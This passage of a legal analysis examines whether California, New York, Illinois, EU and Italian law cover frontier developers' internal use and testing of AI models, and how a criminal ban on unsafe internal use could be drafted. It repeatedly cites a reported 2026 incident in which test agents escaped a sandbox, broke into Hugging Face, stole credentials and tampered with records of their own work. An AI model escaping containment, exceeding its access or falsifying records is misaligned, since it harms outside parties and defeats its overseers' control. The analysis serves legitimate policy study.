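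The legislature weakened several of these provisions in its last weeks of work on the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists how the bill narrowed between the committee's first approval and the latest amendments, dated September 5. The earlier version required developers to disclose risk assessments of internal models to the public. The amended bill requires them only to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff who need to know. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. Gluck's comparison wrongly treats them as part of the published transparency report.

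There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because an account of what an unreleased model can do and how its safeguards fail would help thieves and competitors. But publication would have let outside experts challenge a weak assessment, and the amended bill assigned no one else to do so. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Illinois has since required annual outside audits, and its frameworks must address internal use, so auditors there may examine it.

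Three other changes matter for internal use, although they do not mention it. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. When no customer can see a model, people who work inside the company are often the only witnesses to how it is used. Finally, the legislature narrowed the definition of "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days, so that some kinds count only if they cause harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

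The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did nowhere near $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it under SB 53 only if it fell under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in alone would not have met that clause, but the agents also tampered with some records of their own work, so a regulator could argue that it applied.

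### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper's review identifies three kinds of weakness in these texts: unclear scope, checks that do not keep up with changing models, and regulators' lack of information.

Their main complaint about the scope of the California and New York statutes concerns the word "extensively", which neither statute defines. The test could be how many people use a model, for how long, how closely the company connects it to other systems or how much it relies on the results, and these measures can give different answers. A model that a single team trusts to launch training runs may be far more dangerous than one that hundreds of engineers consult for small questions. As the law stands, each company decides for itself when the review is due.

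Timing is a problem because a developer can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and give it new tasks. By March it may be able to do far more than it could when assessed, but the company, whose own framework defines what is material, could treat each change as immaterial. One assessed model can also split into several variants that develop separately. The next summary to the state will only outline how things stand on one day. A criminal ban that treated deployment as a single moment would have the same problem.

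Their last point is that a regulator needs information to find out whether it has jurisdiction, but often needs jurisdiction before it can demand that information. This problem is worst under the federal bill. The Department of Energy could request a model's weights, but only if it already knew the model existed. New York's register lists the companies the state could ask, but not the models they are running, and California has no register. The quarterly summaries help, but neither state receives the underlying test data or has a way to check what the company writes. How far such a summary would serve as evidence in a trial is a separate problem.

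Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to draw a clearer line, without choosing between them. A law could apply based on a model's function, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it has access to sensitive systems or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This targets the danger fairly well, but outsiders cannot easily verify the facts. Or a law could set a mechanical limit, such as how much computation a developer may use to run a model before it has to comply. Companies would find this harder to evade, but the amount of computation may be a poor measure of the risk.

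The analysis is a close reading of legal texts, and it predates both the Illinois law and any experience of how states enforce their laws. It identifies gaps that a determined company could use to avoid oversight, but it doesn't show that any company has done so. These gaps still matter a good deal for a criminal offence, because defence lawyers will look for them.

### Why these definitions do not suit a crime

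If a legislature made it a crime to "deploy" an unsafe frontier model and took the definition from the state's existing AI law, the offence would not cover any internal use. Borrowing the definition would be quick and would keep the terminology consistent.

The third-party test works well for disclosure. The transparency report that SB 53 requires when a developer deploys a model covers such things as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Customers need this information, and a model used only internally has no customers. If the definition misses a borderline case, the main result is that a report is late or never published, and the legislature can fill the gap with another disclosure duty, as California did. If a criminal offence used the same definition, the offence would not cover anything outside it. Prosecutors could not fill the gap by adding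 a duty, and a company that knew where the limit was could plan around it.

Borrowing New York's abandoned use test would cause the opposite problem, because "to use a frontier model" covers even a single question typed by one engineer. This did little harm in the original RAISE Act, where using a model mostly meant that the developer should already have written a protocol and put safeguards in place. Such duties should begin early. A crime needs a more definite act, because the prosecutor has to show who committed it and when, and staff need to know whether their ordinary work could be criminal. The ban's limit to unreasonable risks would protect most of them, but an engineer who is told to use a tool can rarely judge whether it could contribute to a hundred deaths.

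"Extensively" would cause more trouble in a criminal offence. A disclosure statute can leave the word undefined because the company has to explain its own approach and the state can respond. A jury would have to be sure that the company's use was extensive, with no statutory measure to apply and perhaps only the company's own framework as a guide. Courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know in advance what it forbids.

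The "unreasonable risk" standard raises a related but weaker concern. Criminal law does use such standards, for example when it punishes someone for recklessly causing a death, but there the jury judges the person's behavior after the death has happened. Under the June 2025 text, the risk alone was enough. A civil court could have set a small penalty in a doubtful case, because the act tied the amount to the severity of the violation. A criminal jury would have to convict or acquit based on a disputed forecast of what a model might have done.

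The revenue threshold should also change before it is used in a criminal offence. It spares smaller companies the cost of compliance, which justifies limiting paperwork but is a poor reason to exempt a company with no sales from a criminal ban on running an unsafe model. New York's earlier threshold, based on a developer's spending on computing, would fit an offence of internal use much better.

A drafter can avoid most of this by keeping the present meaning of "deploy" and using a different verb for the crime. One candidate is "use", which California, New York and Illinois already list separately from deployment when they define catastrophic risk as something that can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Another is "operate", which appears in New York's registration rule. A ban on operating a model in defined circumstances would cover a company that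 runs the model internally, and the rules on launch reports could stay the same. The drafter would still have to define those circumstances and decide when running a model is only part of training or testing it.

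## "Putting into service" for one's own use in European law

American states define deployment as giving outsiders access, so a drafter who wants to cover internal use needs another verb. European product law regulates the moment when somebody "puts into service" a product, a phrase that can cover a company that builds a product for itself and never sells it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses the phrase, but only for AI systems. Its main duties on frontier models depend instead on placing a model on the market.

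### How the Act defines its terms

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A chatbot or a coding agent is a system, and the trained model that generates its answers is one part of it. Under the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as frontier models can. The wording in the table comes from the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions.

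| Term | Core of the definition | Covers AI systems? | Covers general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Commercial supply, paid or free, "for distribution or use on the Union market" | Yes | Yes |
| Placing on the market | "The first making available" on the Union market | Yes | Yes |
| Putting into service | Supply for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union", for the intended purpose | Yes | No |
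| Deployer | Anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use | Yes | No |

In European law, the deployer is the user of a system, whereas under the American third-party test a developer deploys a model by giving it to somebody else. A company that builds a system and runs it in its own offices can be both the system's provider and its deployer.

The phrase "for own use" is awkward because supply normally takes two parties, and the AI Act does not define supply. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, infers from related product laws that supply means making something available, so a developer supplies a system for its own use when it gives its staff access. On a stricter reading, the phrase would cover little more than systems that a company commissions from a contractor. Under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on product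 rules, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose.

Suppose a developer builds a coding agent and gives engineers in its Dublin office access to it. On Pistillo's reading, the developer puts the system into service when one of those engineers first uses it for coding, whether or not customers ever get access.

The Act has no equivalent rule for models. Article 1, as reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it lists only rules for placing them on the market.

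The gap matters because the duties most relevant to frontier AI apply to models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Most duties on systems apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are defined largely by their purpose, such as screening job applicants. An in-house coding agent is not normally high-risk. A developer could therefore put such an agent into service with very few duties under the Act, and the duties that deal with loss of control would apply only once the model inside it was on the market.

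The gap is smaller for a model that the developer plans to sell in Europe. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market, and continue developing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it. Such rules can cover that period, but they may not apply at all to a model that its developer never intends to sell.

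### What recital 97 and the Commission's guidelines add

The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and then puts that system into service. An exception, introduced by the words "in any case", removes the duties on models when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

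A developer that runs research agents on an unreleased model meets the integration rule, because the agents are a system and the model is part of it. If the agents do only internal research, the developer can also claim the exception. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception takes precedence over the rule.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties on models began to apply. They give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight are ordinary ways of supplying a model to outsiders, such as through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot. The ninth is a company's in-house use of a model, provided that this use is essential to something the company supplies to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union.

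This example goes further than the recital. If the duties do not apply to inessential internal work, it doesn't follow that essential internal work places a model on the market. The Commission's inference is sensible, but the definition of placing on the market still requires supply "on the Union market", and it is doubtful that supplying a model to a company's own research department meets that requirement.

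The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission says in its FAQ that it will base its enforcement on them, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In his May 2026 revision of his analysis, Pistillo still relied on the 2025 guidelines for this point and still called the question open.

The Commission's test would cover an unreleased model that ranks posts on a public social network, because the network is a service to third parties and the ranking is essential to it. The test would also cover a model that screens a developer's job applicants in Europe, because the model affects their rights.

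It is harder to say whether a coding assistant is essential to a product. Staff wrote software without one a few years ago, so in that sense it isn't. But at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, removing it would presumably delay every release. "Essential" could mean that the product cannot exist without the model or only that the company relies on the model in practice, and neither the recital nor the guidelines specify which.

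Automated AI research probably falls outside the duties on models under the narrower meaning of "essential", because it contributes to products that don't exist yet. A developer that provides no product or service to third parties has an even stronger defence, since none of its internal work can be essential to one. It would owe the duties only if its work affected people's rights in the Union. New York's revenue threshold also excludes such a company.

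The condition about rights can also be hard to apply in advance. An agent that breaks into somebody's private records plainly affects that person's rights, but the developer may not find out until afterwards. A duty to assess risks beforehand would then depend on an accident that the assessment was supposed to prevent.

### Whether the Act covers internal use

In an analysis first circulated in December 2025, Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo Research primer on internal deployment, argues that the EU AI Act covers most internal AI systems and, through them, most internal frontier models. No court has yet ruled on the question.

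Pistillo's argument about models rests mainly on their integration into systems. A model can do little until somebody gives it tools, permissions and computing power, which makes it part of a system. A developer that lets its staff use that system puts it into service, and under recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

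The argument describes internal use accurately, but the exception for purely internal processes counts against it. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but omits it from his conclusion. Another weakness is that the integration rule appears only in a recital. He cites a Court of Justice ruling that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule, but he also relies on cases in which a recital could not override an article. A developer could argue that Article 3 requires supply on a market and that, under those cases, the recital cannot override it.

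Pistillo also makes an argument that does not depend on integration. The definition of "making available" requires a "commercial activity", which the *Blue Guide* explains as providing goods in a business-related context. A similar phrase in an EU regulation on deforestation covers goods for use in a trader's own business. If "commercial activity" has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer could place a model on the market by giving it to its own employees for their work.

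He doubts this reading himself, since it strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. He supports it with the Commission's example of a model "used for internal processes", but leaves out the condition that follows, that the processes must be essential or affect people's rights. With that condition included, the example supports the reading much less.

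Pistillo's argument from consequences is more persuasive. If the Act covers internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a developer could have duties for an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model and none for one built on its most powerful model. That would be a strange result for a safety law. But the legislature may have intended lighter rules for general-purpose models, and Pistillo acknowledges a commentary that describes the rules this way. Even if the gap is accidental, a court may not be able to fill it.

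The Act's wording more plainly supports the view that internal use is not covered. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, mentions putting into service for systems but not for models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo answers that these provisions no longer matter once the developer builds the model into a working system. The Act separately excludes scientific research and testing before a system enters service, but he reads both exclusions narrowly.

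Pistillo's case is much stronger for systems, because the words "for own use" are in the article itself. But the use has to be "in the Union", and most frontier developers are American. Pistillo offers two arguments that the Act could still apply to them. European staff who use an in-house system may make the company a deployer located in the Union. The Act also applies to a system run abroad if its output "is used in the Union", which might include research results sent to a European office. Neither argument would work against a developer that kept the system and its results out of Europe. Pistillo also admits that nobody knows how courts will interpret "in the Union".

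The Act probably covers many AI systems that developers use internally in Europe. If a model will never be sold, the Act's duties on models likely apply only when a product for outsiders or somebody's rights depend on it.

### Products that makers build for themselves

Older product laws are clearer. Suppose a hospital physicist writes a program that calculates radiation doses, and the hospital uses it only for its own patients. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, the hospital has put a device into service even though it sold nothing. The device must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, but the hospital is exempt from most of the other rules, including the certification a commercial manufacturer would need.

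In return, the hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity. It must work under a suitable quality management system, document the design and manufacture, and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It must also publish a declaration about the device, answer questions from the authorities and correct problems that appear in use. The concession does not apply to devices manufactured on an industrial scale.

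Machinery law is stricter. The Machinery Directive of 2006 treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer. A car-parts company that builds a press for its own production line must therefore make sure that the press meets the essential health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark before putting it into service. These are largely the steps it would take to sell the press. A new regulation, due to apply from January 2027, keeps own use within the definition of a manufacturer.

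Both laws cover own use because the danger doesn't depend on a sale. An unguarded press can crush a worker's hand whether the employer bought or built the machine. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can break into other companies' systems from its developer's servers. A legislature that covered internal use of frontier models would be following an established European practice, which the AI Act already follows for AI systems.

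The hospital rules would be the better pattern for AI, because they keep the safety requirements and drop much of what only a seller needs to do. But they would be too lenient for a frontier developer, because they are meant for institutions that make a few devices for needs the market does not meet. Anthropic's tens of thousands of research agents look much closer to industrial scale.

The comparison also fails because a press stays roughly the same after its first use until someone modifies it, whereas a developer may retrain a model while staff are using it. A check before the model's first use would therefore soon be out of date.

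### Fines under the Act and a new crime in Italy

The AI Act enforces its duties with administrative fines, not criminal penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

Member states can pass their own criminal laws, and Italy has gone furthest towards an offence of unsafe use. Law 132 of September 23, 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes. The law does not itself punish unsafe use, but Article 24 requires the government to write offences for people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt safety measures when they produce, distribute or professionally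 use AI systems, if the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety or to the security of the state.

The Italian government sent its draft decree to parliament on June 24, 2026. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft has 22 articles, and its second part contains criminal provisions on the unlawful making and use of AI systems. The Council of Ministers gave the decree final approval on August 4, but such a decree takes effect only after publication in the official gazette.

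The decree adds Article 437-bis to the penal code. In the July draft, the offence applied to anyone involved in designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system who failed to adopt technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions. The decree also makes companies liable for the offence under Italy's 2001 law on corporate responsibility for crimes.

Italy has therefore approved an offence that can be committed without releasing a system or supplying it to a customer. Both an engineer who trains a system and a company that uses it for its own business can commit the crime, which consists of failing to take precautions. However, the offence covers only high-risk systems, and under the AI Act a powerful model does not by itself make a system high-risk. Such an offence would probably not have covered the research agents that broke into Hugging Face, because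 the Act has no high-risk category for hacking tests or AI research.

The phrase "suited to preventing malfunctions" is also vague. For high-risk systems, a court can use the AI Act's detailed requirements to decide which measures were suitable. An offence about frontier models would need its own list of measures, or a regulator to write one, because engineers still disagree about which safeguards work.

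### What a criminal drafter could borrow

The most useful phrase to borrow is "for own use", because it stops a developer from arguing that the offence requires a customer. The drafter should leave out "supply" and write that a developer puts a system into service when it first uses the system, or lets its staff use it, for the company's own work. A prosecutor could then identify the date of first use and the decision to allow it.

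House Bill 1709, the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), used a phrase with a similar reach, "put into effect", for deploying a high-risk AI system. In ordinary English, a company can put a system into effect for itself. Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed the bill in December 2024 and replaced it in March 2025 with the much narrower House Bill 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted law drops the rules for high-risk systems and mainly prohibits AI developed or deployed with the intent to cause particular harms, such as inciting violence or self-harm. Its penalties are civil. Even the first bill was mostly about systems that help make decisions on matters such as jobs and credit, so it would have done little about a model used for AI research.

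One circumstance of the crime, based on Pistillo's integration argument, could be that a developer has connected a model of a certain capability to tools that let it act outside a sealed environment. This is easier to prove than "extensive" use because someone has to grant the permissions, and the company's systems will normally record it. It also targets the danger more directly, since the agents in the 2026 incidents did damage through the access they had. Developers can connect tools for tests as well as for ordinary work, so the offence would still need a rule for testing.

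The rule that some internal use places a model on the market is poorly suited to a criminal statute. Under European human rights law, people must be able to tell from the law what conduct is criminal, and courts may not extend an offence to the accused's disadvantage. A recital and a non-binding guideline are weak support for the idea that a company places a model on the market by using it in its own laboratory. The Commission can defend that idea in a dispute over a fine, but a criminal court should acquit if it has any real doubt that the statute covers the conduct.

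The word "essential" would fail for similar reasons. A manager would have to predict whether a court would consider the company's research tool essential to its products, and the answer could change as staff came to depend on the tool. The condition about people's rights is worse, because almost any accident involving personal data would satisfy it after the fact.

The term "intended purpose" creates a less obvious problem. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An internal research model may have no sales materials and hardly any instructions, which leaves mainly the technical documentation, written by the developer. The developer could describe the purpose so narrowly that everyday use of the model never counts as use for the intended purpose. A criminal statute should therefore refer to what the company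 actually did with the model.

A drafter would also have to decide when a retrained model needs a new check, since "first use" happens only once. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A similar threshold for retraining would give developers and prosecutors a number to apply. But a developer can give a model new tools, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, with far less computation, so the statute would have to list changes in access and safeguards separately.

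## Separating use from training and testing

A developer can find out whether a model is dangerous only by running it. If the law made it a crime to run an unsafe frontier model, the test of its hacking ability that revealed the danger would be an offence, and so would the training before it. Any prohibition on internal use therefore has to allow training and testing, and California, New York and the European Union differ in how much they allow.

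### How the exemptions compare

SB 1047 had the strictest wording of the American bills, because its exemption for training and "reasonable evaluation" did not cover use that also had another purpose. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), "reasonable" most naturally describes only the evaluation, so a developer could lose the exemption through a careless test but not through a careless training run. The evaluation also had to be of the model itself, so a developer that used its current model to grade a successor's answers in a safety test would not have been exempt.

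Other duties in the bill still applied to training and testing. Before it began to train a covered model, the developer had to install security protections and be able to shut down the model, its derivatives and the training. It also had to take reasonable care that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased that risk, even during a test, the developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

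New York's legislators loosened their exemption as the bill progressed. The first Assembly print allowed a developer to use a model "as reasonably necessary for" training, development or evaluation, so a court could have asked whether a test really needed a live internet connection. In the Senate version that passed, the phrase is just "for", so a court could ask only whether the developer was testing. The passed text did keep a 72-hour reporting duty much like California's.

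Pistillo separates two exclusions in the AI Act by what the developer is doing. Article 2(8) covers researching, testing and developing a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) covers work done with a model or system that the developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Article 2(8) has a limit that neither American bill has. It does not protect testing in the real world, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. It also stops applying once the system enters service, which is when "use" starts under the Commission's guidelines, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. European law thus avoids any overlap between testing and use, but somebody still has to decide when an internal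 tool has entered service.

Article 2(6) could matter a great deal to a company whose agents do AI research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because one of the Act's recitals contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. He bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done "under controlled conditions" with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive, in order to study deception, would count as scientific research, but agents that improve the company's training methods would not.

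Kwon and Casper take the same view, but Pistillo concedes that the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific instrument, and a general discovery about learning may end up in the next commercial model. The EU's data protection regulation also counts against this view, since one of its recitals treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific. In any case, the distinction would be a poor basis for a crime, because an experiment with a dangerous model is no safer when the company doesn't expect to sell the result.

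American laws that depend on whether a third party receives the model need no exemption for the developer's own staff. They exempt giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, and their reporting rules contain a more precise exemption. In SB 53's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls causes a reportable incident only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The U.S. House of Representatives proposal has almost the same clause. Lying during a test for lying therefore doesn't trigger a report, but falsifying records during a hacking test might, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A criminal exemption could likewise protect the developer only for the behaviour it set out to test.

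### The Hugging Face attack under each exemption

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its purpose was still evaluation after they had escaped the sandbox and were running commands on another company's servers. An exemption that depends on the developer's purpose therefore continues to apply after the test has gone wrong.

The RAISE Act as passed shows this most clearly. OpenAI was evaluating a frontier model, so it was not deploying one, regardless of how carefully it ran the test. Under the earlier "reasonably necessary" wording, OpenAI could at least have argued that it had to reduce the safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. It would have been harder to explain why OpenAI needed to resume the test two days after taking the affected system offline.

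Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the evaluation was not "reasonable", since staff had already seen agents misbehave in the same test. That would have removed the exemption, but to prove a violation the state would also have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a cyberattack, critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. A separate category covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The break-in fell far short of both, though one could fairly ask what the same agents might have done elsewhere.

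Article 2(8) of the AI Act would probably have protected OpenAI too, even if the test had taken place in Europe. That protection doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI had planned to test in a simulated environment. An accidental escape doesn't fit the definition well, and a criminal court should not stretch the definition to cover it.

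### Seven cases under four definitions

The table shows which kinds of internal activity count as use or deployment under each definition. It does not cover whether the model is unsafe, which a prosecutor would have to prove separately. California, New York and Illinois now use the third-party test in their laws. The last column concerns AI systems and assumes that the activity takes place in the EU.

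| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | Third-party test | Putting into service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed capability test | No | No | No | No |
| Training run with internet tools | No | No | No | Doubtful, probably no |
| Coding assistant for all staff | Yes | Yes for ordinary software, doubtful for work on the next model | No | Yes |
| Agents doing AI research | Yes for work on a new model, doubtful for work on a revision of the same one | Doubtful | No | Doubtful, probably yes |
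| Agent pilot with internet access | Doubtful | Doubtful, probably no | No | Doubtful |
| Contractor using the model to maintain the company's software | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, probably yes | Yes |
| Unreleased model behind a public product | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, probably no | Yes |

SB 1047 is clearer on AI research because it set a threshold for when a retrained model becomes a new one. Until 2027, the fine-tuning would have had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that, the result would have been a derivative of the original model, and a developer could have argued that agents working on it were only helping to train the same model. New York's text had no such threshold. In Europe, the answer depends on whether a court accepts Pistillo's view that product-oriented research falls outside Article 2(6).

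The pilot is hard to classify under three of the definitions. Under SB 1047, the developer would have to show that the pilot was a reasonable evaluation and had no other purpose, which is difficult if the agents' work was also useful to the company. New York's exemption did not require either. In Europe, a pilot on the open internet may be real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exempt from the Act. Even if the Act applied, a court would still have to decide whether the developer had put the system into service or was only trying it out.

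The contractor's case is the only one where a third-party test probably applies to work done inside the company. California's law doesn't define a third party. An outside firm surely is one, but a freelancer who sits with the staff and uses a company account may not be. New York's amended RAISE Act has an exception for outside testers, but it would not cover a contractor who uses the model to fix the payroll program, even though an employee could do the same job without it counting as deployment.

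### How American courts read "use"

A drafter may not be able to rely on the ordinary meaning of "use" to settle these cases. The U.S. Supreme Court has tried several times to define the word in criminal statutes, with differing results.

In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a man who offered an undercover officer an automatic pistol in exchange for cocaine had used the gun. Federal law imposed an extra sentence on anyone who "uses" a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime, and for a gun of this kind the extra sentence was 30 years. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that using an object ordinarily means using it for its intended purpose. He gave the example that someone who asks whether you use a cane is asking about one you walk with, not one on display in the hall.

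The majority's reading would make "use" of a frontier model very broad. It would cover testing, because an engineer who runs a model to find out whether it will help build a weapon employs it for the company's benefit, even though nobody intends it to be a weapons adviser. The statute would therefore need an express exemption for testing. Scalia's reading would exclude some tests, but it would also give the developer a reason to define the model's intended purpose narrowly.

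Two years later, in *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Court unanimously read the same provision more narrowly. One defendant had a loaded pistol in the boot of his car, and the other had an unloaded one locked in a trunk in her bedroom. The Court held that "use" requires active employment of the gun, such as firing, displaying or bartering it, and that storing it near drugs is not enough. Congress amended the statute in 1998 to cover possession in furtherance of the crime.

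By analogy, a developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights on a server isn't using the model. *Bailey* also reasoned that, because the statute punished anyone who "uses or carries" a gun, a very broad meaning of "use" would make "carries" redundant. If a criminal statute borrowed SB 53's list, which names development and use separately, defence lawyers could argue that running a model in training is development and therefore not use. Evaluation is not on the list, so the argument wouldn't cover it, and an exemption would still be needed.

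*Dubin v. United States* (2023) concerned a different law, the aggravated identity theft statute, which adds two years in prison for anyone who "uses" another person's identification in relation to certain crimes. David Dubin had helped overbill Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by overstating the qualifications of an employee who tested a patient. Prosecutors also charged him with aggravated identity theft because the bill included the patient's Medicaid number. The Court threw out that conviction, holding that the use must be at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal. Dubin's fraud lay in misstating the employee's qualifications, and the patient's number was incidental to it.

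*Dubin* would matter most if a legislature punished the use of an unsafe model "in relation to" some harm. Suppose an agent causes an accident with a program, and an unreleased model had tidied the program's comments months earlier. The model played a part, but its use was not at the crux of the wrong. If the crime is simply running the model, the ruling helps the accused less, because running it is the entire wrong. The justices were also reluctant to let one common verb turn everyday billing into a serious crime. A judge might feel the same about an engineer who typed one question into an unsafe model.

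All three interpret federal statutes, so they don't bind a state court reading a state law. Each result also depended heavily on the surrounding words. A drafter would be safest to assume that "use" needs its own definition.

### Vagueness and lenity

A constitutional rule and an interpretive rule limit how much a legislature can leave undefined. Under the vagueness doctrine, a court strikes down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or it invites arbitrary enforcement. Under the rule of lenity, a court that can't resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute adopts the reading that favours the accused.

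A ban on "extensive internal use" of an unsafe model could be challenged as too vague, but courts might uphold it. The Supreme Court has accepted criminal laws that depend on a matter of degree since at least *Nash v. United States* (1913), when it upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade. It has also said that requiring knowledge or intent can make an imprecise law fairer, because it protects people who cross the line by accident. Some use would be extensive by any definition, such as Anthropic's use of about 30,000 agents on one internal platform. Use by a team of twelve, or of a tool that half the company opened once, would be harder to classify.

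The "unreasonable risk" standard raises a different problem. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime and estimate its risk, whatever the defendant had actually done. The Court added that it saw no general difficulty with applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. An AI offence would concern a real model with known permissions, so it would be closer to the standards the Court accepted. But if jurors had to imagine what the model might have done on another day, with tools it didn't have, the offence would be closer to the provision the Court struck down.

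Lenity applies only in limited circumstances. The majority in *Smith* held that the possibility of a narrower reading of "use" was not enough to trigger it, and later cases reserve it for "grievous" ambiguity. It would help little with "extensive", which has one meaning but no clear boundary. It could help a lot in a dispute over whether an exemption for training "the frontier model" includes training its successor, because the court would have to choose between two definite readings. If neither reading were better, the developer would win. Lenity also varies between states. The penal codes of California and New York both reject the old rule that courts must read criminal statutes strictly, although California's courts still favour the accused when two readings are about equally good.

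### Where use could begin

The exemptions so far all depend on purpose, which fits the way criminal law usually assigns blame, but an internal model often has two purposes at once. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company made available to staff during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation, with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Neither requiring testing to be the only purpose nor requiring it to be the main purpose seems right here. The first rule would have ended the exemption as soon as an engineer got some useful work out of the model, while the second might have extended it until release.

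SB 1047 would have required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using a covered model for something other than training or evaluation. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. The company would therefore have had to choose a date for the start of use, though it could still have chosen a late one.

Users are easier to count than purposes, but their number is a poor measure of danger. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a threshold of a hundred employees would have missed it. Companies could also keep the number down by giving the model to agents instead of people. Counting agents would solve that, but it would treat thousands of copies in a sealed test the same as thousands of copies at work.

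Permissions are a better measure. SB 1047 already counted giving a model access to tools or data as a "post-training modification", along with removing its safeguards and combining it with other software, even if the developer never changed the weights. A statute could say that use begins when a developer first allows a model to change live code, spend money or start training runs. But a rule about granted permissions would not cover what agents do with access that nobody gave them, such as the credentials that some of the July agents stole.

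Of the permissions a developer can give a model, a connection to outside systems matters most to third parties. But if any connection counted as use, so would the many training runs that let a model search the web. The statute should treat open access differently from a connection limited to stored copies of web pages or a list of approved sites. A test based on connections would also not cover harm that at first stays within the company, such as when a flawed model corrupts its successor without going online.

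For that danger, the relevant marker is whether the company relies on the model's outputs. Of the functional criteria Kwon and Casper discuss, this is the hardest to assign a date to, because dependence grows gradually. A drafter could instead specify events, such as the first time the company trains another model on this model's output or puts code the model wrote into live systems without human review. Each event happens on a definite date and usually results from a decision. A jury could apply tests based on these events, though they would cover only part of what people mean by reliance.

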